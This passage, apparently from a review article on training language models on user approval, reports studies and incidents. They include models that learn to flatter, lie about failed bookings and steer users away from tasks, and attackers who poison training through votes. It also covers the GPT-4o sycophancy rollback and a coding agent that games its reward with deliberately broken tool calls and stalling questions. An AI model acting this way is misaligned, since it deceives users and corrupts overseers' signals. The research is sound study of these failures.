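Standard benchmarks may not contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity, and often found little change even in models trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. But the behaviour spread to kinds of problem that the team had left out of training, and the model trained on action advice also lied about bookings.

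Checking conversations that resemble the training data and comparing results between groups of users is more effective. Outside evaluators would find this difficult because they normally don't have the training conversations. An LLM judge recognised most harmful answers in therapy talk and political questions, but often missed the subtler ones in the other two settings.

The model's written reasoning was also unreliable. When the team prompted a trained model to explain its aims before answering, the explanation usually justified harmful advice as good for the user.

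### Remedies that changed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues added examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's benchmark scores, so the scores overstated how much safer the model had become.

The team also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a plain yes-or-no question, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale. In another version, they kept the harmful conversations and labelled them as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

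In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model began to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user who drops the plan has no failed booking to complain about. The team had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool and that hiding the tool's errors was deceptive, but the filter still missed many of these cases.

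In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. A likely reason is that training kept selecting the most pleasing answers that passed the filter, which pushed the model towards the limit of what the filter allowed.

A different remedy is to delay the rating. *RLHS* (2025) reports that ratings given straight after a consultation often misrepresent how useful the advice was, and that training on them makes models mislead people. Its method simulates what happens after the advice and shows the result to the evaluator before they rate it. This substantially reduced the problem. A delay should help with a false booking, which the customer will eventually discover, but it would help less with political flattery, which a user may never regret.

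### Whether the simulations exaggerate the risk

The strongest reason to doubt these results is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad answers. In these simulations, the booking tool always failed and risky actions always turned out well. Developers also usually train models on signals besides user approval, which could counteract the effects of training on approval.

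Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their settings are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. Their 2% result means that only a small minority of real users would have to resemble the simulated ones for the behaviour to emerge. They didn't test real users because of the cost and the ethical problems. They point to a study from the same period in which training on human evaluators' approval made models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. They expect users to be easier to manipulate than paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it.

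The experiments with safety data partly answer the objection about other training signals, since the model still learned harmful behaviour. But an experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers can make a difference. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make a personal judgment for the user or confirm a doubtful belief, sampled 32 answers to each, and used such a reward model to select among them. Stronger selection neither raised nor lowered the rate of problematic answers by much, whereas selecting for raw approval might have raised it.

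Their data from real users also suggest which harms show up in approval ratings. Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had followed the model's advice against their own values, often because they already regretted doing so. Deployed products, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, offer more direct evidence about whether these incentives matter outside simulations.

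### What happened in other models

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model with GRPO on 600 prompts, comparing five answers per prompt. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, and the researchers measured how much more harmful each model's answers were to these users than to the others.

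Larger models singled out susceptible users less in therapy talk (Spearman correlation with model size −0.84), but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). In therapy talk, the larger models earned high ratings with answers that were much less harmful. For example, asking the user questions raised ratings in both therapy talk and action advice. Training on imperfect approval therefore doesn't always make a model harmful.

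Eshuijs and colleagues changed the action-advice setting in stages to find out why its results differed from those of therapy talk. Describing the chatbot as a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those of therapy talk only when the team also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style. They interpret this to mean that larger models respond better to clear reasons for caution, but are also better at noticing and exploiting a tone that asks for validation.

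Earlier safety training also mattered. Two 7-billion-parameter models that had only been pretrained became about as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that GRPO preserves some of the protection from safety training because it compares a few answers to the same prompt. Williams and colleagues instead picked the ten best conversations out of 160, which gives a rare harmful answer more chance of entering the training data.

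The models in this study were fairly old and small, and a second language model often disagreed with the ratings from the simulated users. The study is therefore better evidence that results vary between settings than that large models are safe in therapy.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people who chose between two messages. One version of the training taught the model to imitate the message that most of them preferred. Another also taught it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims, and the table gives the percentage that contained them.

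| Model | Type of message | Before | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sales | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen | Election | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Qwen | Social media | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Llama | Sales | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Llama | Election | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama | Social media | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. Training on the comments as well didn't reliably reduce them, which suggests that keeping the content of feedback doesn't remove a bad incentive when people like the wrong things.

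El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. This is good evidence that gains in approval can carry over from simulated audiences to people. It doesn't show that people were rewarding deception, because training added only about three misleading pitches per thousand.

### Votes that plant false information

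*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied the reverse problem, in which a user manipulates the model. The attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and vote on answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes a true one, then approves the false statement and rejects the true one. If the developer trains on these votes, the false statement may later appear in answers to other users.

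In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. The team trained Zephyr-7B on them with KTO. The model then chose a false claim about an invented animal on 51% to 65% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

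The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. Claims about the invented animal and the financial news didn't appear in its answers even when the attacker supplied 2,000 of 5,000 examples. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. After training on 200 malicious examples, the model included a known security flaw in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to write than to override its knowledge.

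When they repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. They call the effects comparable to KTO's, but the multiple-choice effect was far smaller.

A large majority of honest votes did little to protect the model. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The ordinary examples were about other subjects, so they did little to counter the false claim.

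A developer could limit how much any one account influences training, exclude answers whose wording the user supplied, and check factual claims before reinforcing them. Hillel and colleagues call for better defences but don't test any. Limiting each account's influence would make their attack harder, since it needs at least a hundred or so votes for the same claim, but an attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

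### Separating helpful users from trolls

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a user's dishonest labels can be detected by looking at that user's other labels. They trained a small classifier on 200 labelled examples to recognise unsafe messages. Half of the simulated users were helpers who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls. The main kind of troll reversed 80% of its labels. "Lazy" trolls labelled 80% of messages at random, while "gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and marked them all as safe.

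To find suspicious labels, the team trained classifiers on part of the data and compared their predictions with users' labels on the rest. The team could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, all the labels of users with many disagreements, or both. The table gives the final classifier's error rate, which would be 50% with guessing.

| What the team removed | No trolls | Reversing trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
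|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Troll examples, using the true labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Combining the two filters removed most of the damage from reversing trolls, but nearly half of the examples they discarded had correct labels. Filtering also slightly raised the error rate when there were no trolls.

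All three filters did worse than no filter with gaslight trolls. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of the same subtle kind, so the classifiers had little to compare the trolls' labels against. An attacker who invents an animal creates a similar problem, because honest users have no reason to mention that animal.

Ju and colleagues also tested messages from people who talked to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality. A method that considered each person's other messages identified the poor ones more accurately than a method that judged each message separately. The test covered messages rather than votes, so it supports filtering votes only indirectly.

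A filter of this kind might also exclude votes from the susceptible users in therapy talk, even though they vote sincerely. That could weaken the model's incentive to exploit them, but it could also exclude votes from people with unusual but reasonable preferences.

### Why more data doesn't remove an incentive

Lazy trolls did less damage than reversing trolls, but they also gave half as many wrong labels, because a random label is right half the time. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of intent. A calculation with equal amounts of interference makes the difference clearer.

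Suppose again that ordinary users approve of an honest answer 70% of the time and a flattering one 60% of the time. If a random fifth of all votes are reversed by accident, the approval rates become 62% and 56%, so the honest answer's lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 6. With 100 votes on each answer, the flattering one will come out ahead about one time in five, but with 10,000 votes on each, this almost never happens.

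If a fifth of users always approve of flattery and never of honesty, the honest answer's approval rate is 56% and the flattering one's is 68%. With 100 votes on each, the honest answer still comes out ahead by luck about one time in 25. With 10,000, it almost never does, so more data makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

If only 2% of users are susceptible, the honest answer gets more approval on average, but a larger log makes those users easier to identify. A thousand conversations include about 20 of theirs, and a million include about 20,000, which gives training far more examples from which to learn a faint cue in how they write.

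## Evidence from deployed products

Products with real users show what people's approval teaches a model better than simulations do. But companies tend to change several things at once, and they rarely publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on user feedback.

### Star ratings and search terms at eBay

Kreutzer and colleagues studied eBay's system for translating product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the original and were asked to rate the translation from one to five stars. eBay didn't explain what each rating meant. The log held about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles had the top rating.

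Three bilingual annotators re-rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the users' ratings (Spearman −0.05). But the annotators also hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.12), so the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the users were wrong. One title listed three kinds of bean, including "Purple King". The Spanish version left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to a different variety. Users gave this translation one star, which seems more accurate than the annotators' average of 4.66.

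Three other annotators reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42.3% of them. They mostly accepted the high ratings and rejected the low ones. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that some shoppers were reacting to the photograph, the product or the purchase instead of the translation.

The team then trained a translation model that had no earlier training on product titles. The table compares several ways of using the star ratings. Higher scores are better for BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and lower scores are better for TER, which measures how much editing a translation needs to match the human one.

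| Training | BLEU | TER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.38 | 57.58 |
| Star ratings as rewards | 28.19 | 57.80 |
| Random ratings as rewards | 28.19 | 57.64 |
| Star ratings plus a model that predicts them | 28.41 | 64.25 |
| Imitating translations with five stars | 34.35 | 47.99 |
| Imitating a random selection of the same size | 34.16 | 48.12 |
| Imitating all the rated translations | 34.47 | 47.97 |

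Random ratings worked as well as real ones, which shows that the stars contributed nothing. A similar test, with shuffled labels, would help to explain Vicuna's lower scores. Imitating the logged translations helped a great deal, but using only those with five stars made no significant difference. The model gained from training on product titles, much as Mistral gained from training on any chats at all.

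In one case, using the ratings did harm. The team trained a second model to predict the star ratings, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the real ones (0.12), and it gave high scores to translations with serious faults. Training the translation model on those predictions raised the predicted rating slightly, left BLEU about the same and made TER 6.7 points worse than before training.

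Searches provided a different kind of feedback. When a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the system stored it with the query. After removing cases where the query or the search had probably gone wrong, the team had 164,065 clicked titles.

One measure of the translated titles was the share of the query's words they contained. On a test set, that share was 46.0% before training on user feedback, 63.2% after the model was trained to imitate all the clicked titles, and 68.1% when a reward for each matching word was added. BLEU rose from 28.38 to 34.39 with imitation and to 34.52 with the word reward, while TER, for which lower is better, fell from 57.58 to 47.94 and then to 46.91.

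The search feedback improved translation, but imitation produced nearly all of the six-point gain in BLEU. The reward added only 0.13 points. It had a larger effect on the share of matching words, which it directly rewarded. Kreutzer and colleagues note that without the imitation, the model would have learned to write titles containing only the query.

The team also used the queries as a yes-or-no filter, keeping only titles that contained every word of the query. This gave a BLEU score of 34.17, against 34.13 for a random selection of the same size. The feedback therefore helped when it identified particular words, but barely helped as a label on a whole title.

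The searches may have taught the model more than the stars did for several reasons. Shoppers typed their queries to find something they wanted, before they saw any translation, so the photograph or a late delivery couldn't affect the words they chose. The query also indicates which words in the title are right. It can be used to score translations that no shopper has seen, which avoids the problem of logs with one answer per prompt. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributed. The team also didn't test the retrained models on live shoppers, so the results concern translation quality and not whether people found or bought more.

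### Choosing replies that keep people talking

A chatbot has no search query to compare its replies with, so developers have to guess whether a reply was good from what users do next. Pang, Roller and colleagues compared several ways of guessing in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages that people had sent to Meta's BlenderBot, along with the chatbot's replies.

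For each guess, or proxy, the team labelled every reply good or bad. One proxy counted a reply as good if the user answered it at all, and others required an answer of a certain length or mood. The team then trained a classifier to predict each proxy's labels. BlenderBot wrote 20 possible replies to each message, and the classifier picked the one it scored highest. Like training on the labels, this favours replies likely to be labelled good, though it leaves the chatbot itself unchanged.

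Five crowdworkers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary one. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 labeled which replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| What the classifier predicted about the user's next message | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary reply) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
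| There will be one | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Only the leads of 12 and 9.5 points are statistically significant at the 5% level. As a control, the team picked the reply that was most probable under BlenderBot itself, which gave a lead of 3 points.

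Proxies for a longer conversation tended to make replies more unfriendly or controversial. Favouring replies that would get any answer at all produced the most controversial messages, perhaps because provoking people is a good way to get another response. Favouring replies that would get long answers increased unfriendliness but not controversy. The proxies that required a positive or joyful answer reduced both.

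Each rate comes from only 200 replies, so the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5% (34 to 49 replies) could still be chance. The differences in unfriendliness are even less certain. The fall from 34 to 17 for the joyful proxy is less likely to be chance.

The best-liked proxy, long answers, was also one of the two that produced the most unfriendly replies. When the team removed replies that were off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere, the long-answer proxy's lead grew from 12 to about 16 points, and the joyful proxy's lead grew to about 17. Average human ratings of single replies can therefore improve while a minority of the replies get worse. Pang and colleagues add that avoiding controversy also has a drawback, since a chatbot might steer away from serious subjects such as injustice.

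The crowdworkers read recorded conversations and judged one reply at a time. Their preferences show that a simple label taken from users' behaviour can improve a reply. They do not show how the users in those conversations would have reacted, or whether those users would have been glad to keep talking.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

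OpenAI explained the problem in two posts. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, dated 2 May 2025, adds that the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, among others. One of them was a new reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down.

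OpenAI thinks that these changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it doesn't describe that signal or say how much weight the thumbs ratings had. A second reward can weaken the first one's influence without changing its scores. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while their predicted approval rates are 0.60 and 0.85. If training multiplies the approval rate by a weight and adds the result to the primary score, the flattering answer gets the higher total once the weight exceeds 0.4.

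It is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. To measure the contribution of the ratings, OpenAI would have to train the same update without them and compare the two models, and it has published no such test.

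Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) make a stronger claim about the cause in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They write that OpenAI's teams traced it to putting too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

According to the same article, the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. If thumbs ratings became a reward only in April, they can't explain the sycophancy in March. But OpenAI's first post describes the ratings as a normal part of how the company trains its models, which leaves the timing unclear. Willison (2025), commenting on the second post, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings this way before, after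 collecting them for years.

### Why the tests passed

OpenAI had evaluated the update offline on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. It had also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the rest kept the old one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

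The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs up should do well on those ratings whether its answers have become more useful or only more flattering.

Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had already set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to its favourable numbers than to the impressions of a few experienced people, and later called this "the wrong call".

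Users complained soon after the release. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said it had potential. A thumbs up rates a single answer, and a user may welcome a single compliment. A pattern of flattery is easier to notice over many answers, or when people compare answers in public, which may be why users objected so quickly to a model that had done well in the A/B test.

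Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that thumbs ratings also encourage flattery because the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. A user who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing it praised, while a paid annotator does not.

OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some versions early and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode is good evidence that users' short-term approval can favour a model that its developer withdraws within days. It is weaker evidence about how much of the change came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

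### A controlled test with heart reactions

Unlike OpenAI's account, Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how strongly their training rewarded "Love". "Love" is a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply.

Users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The team trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples. The team then trained the chat model with this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which came from paid annotators' judgments. The helpfulness reward always had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3.

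Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score, relative to the first row | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one. The 28% gain is much more certain than the 9.7% gain, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but some users send many prompts and may give many hearts.

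The lower helpfulness scores are the closest thing to a measurement of the harm from training on approval in a live product. They come from a reward model rather than users, and they compare the versions with each other, so they don't establish that either version became less helpful than the model was before any of this training. Part of the loss could come from dilution, since helpfulness made up 70% of the total weight in the first version and 54% in the third. This dilution is a small-scale, visible case of the effect that OpenAI describes. Safety scores also dropped by a similar amount in both versions trained on hearts.

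Most of the change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it replied with a goodbye each time.

The chat model learned to say "bye" because people often give a heart as they leave. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have a heart, and the reward model learned that association. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, and filtering the data barely reduced this problem.

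Hearts were still informative. Before training the chatbot on hearts, Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten earlier versions, and its scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week. People who enjoy the product may both give more hearts and keep using it, so this doesn't show that extra hearts bring people back.

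The team thinks it could prevent needless goodbyes by rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. In the published experiment, the team added the rewards together, so a large enough gain in predicted hearts could make up for a less helpful reply.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic have measured sycophancy since

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't say what had changed. OpenAI also wrote that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The April version of GPT-4o had done well on daily returns too, so this measure alone wouldn't have stopped its release.

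OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published three days later, describes the approach to training more clearly. OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those in ChatGPT and used the score as a reward in training. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

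Many other things changed between the two models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the new reward. If the test scored answers much as the reward did, some of the improvement may also reflect training towards the test. The live figures are more reassuring because they come from ordinary conversations, though a sycophancy detector can still miss subtler forms.

OpenAI continued to learn from user reactions with GPT-5, which included a router that selects either a fast model or a slower, more thorough one to answer. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals such as users switching models, their preferences between answers, and measured correctness. Training on preferences is less risky for the router than for the chat model itself, because the router only chooses between models and can't learn to write more flattering answers.

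In May 2025, OpenAI said that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its checks before release. By October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* included tests of emotional reliance and mental health, built around cases that its models had handled badly. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI explains that such tests focus on near-worst cases, while measuring live use shows how common a problem is and how users change their behaviour in response to the model.

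To estimate how often GPT-5.5, released in 2026, would produce forbidden content, OpenAI took recent conversations with identifying details removed, had the model write a new final reply in each, and labelled those replies automatically. The same method could estimate sycophancy before a release without relying on whether people liked the answers.

In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found much less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet model but slightly more of the opposite fault, "wet blanket" replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A developer who measures only sycophancy could miss that increase.

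Companies say much less about whether they use ratings as training data. The GPT-5 report lists information that users "provide or generate" among its sources, but doesn't mention thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web data, public and private datasets and text written by other models, and says that paid workers help through "preference selection". Those passages don't mention ratings from users.

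The commercial incentive to please users also remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 cold, and that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### A coding agent retrained several times a day

Composer, the coding agent in the Cursor editor, has the fastest published cycle of use and retraining. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a process that turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and can release the new version, all in about five hours. Because the cycle is so short, the model learns mostly from reactions to its own current behaviour, which is when negative labels are, in theory, most useful.

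In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error or number of users. The three results may not be independent, since faster responses could by themselves make people less dissatisfied.

Training on these rewards also produced two kinds of cheating. One involved the tools Composer uses, for example to read a file or run a command. The team at first discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so it learned to make broken calls on purpose on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success scores +1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, so a broken call scores higher. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

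The second case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is sometimes right. Composer began asking them to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward. In the product studied in *CharacterFlywheel*, users' clicks had risked making the model ask too few questions. Whether a model asks too many or too few depends on how the developer turns users' reactions into rewards, as well as on what users want.

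Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch in a live product, because users complain when the model avoids the work they need done, provided the reward captures what users want. The two faults they describe were visible in records of tool calls and edits. A flattering answer gives no such sign, and in the GPT-4o test it raised the measures OpenAI was watching.

Whether a user keeps a code edit is a better measure than a thumbs up, for much the same reason that eBay's search terms were better than stars. The user is trying to get something done, and keeps the code if it seems to work. Follow-up messages are more ambiguous. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone et al., 2025) proposes counting a request to refine an answer as a negative signal and a new question as a positive one. By that rule,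 the late request for a vegan pasta recipe would count against the original recipe.

Composer's users usually react within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work alone for longer, which would make reactions rarer but clearer because people would be judging finished work. How clear the reactions are will depend on how thoroughly people check that work. Code with a hidden bug can stay in a project for months, and the log records it as a success until someone finds the bug.
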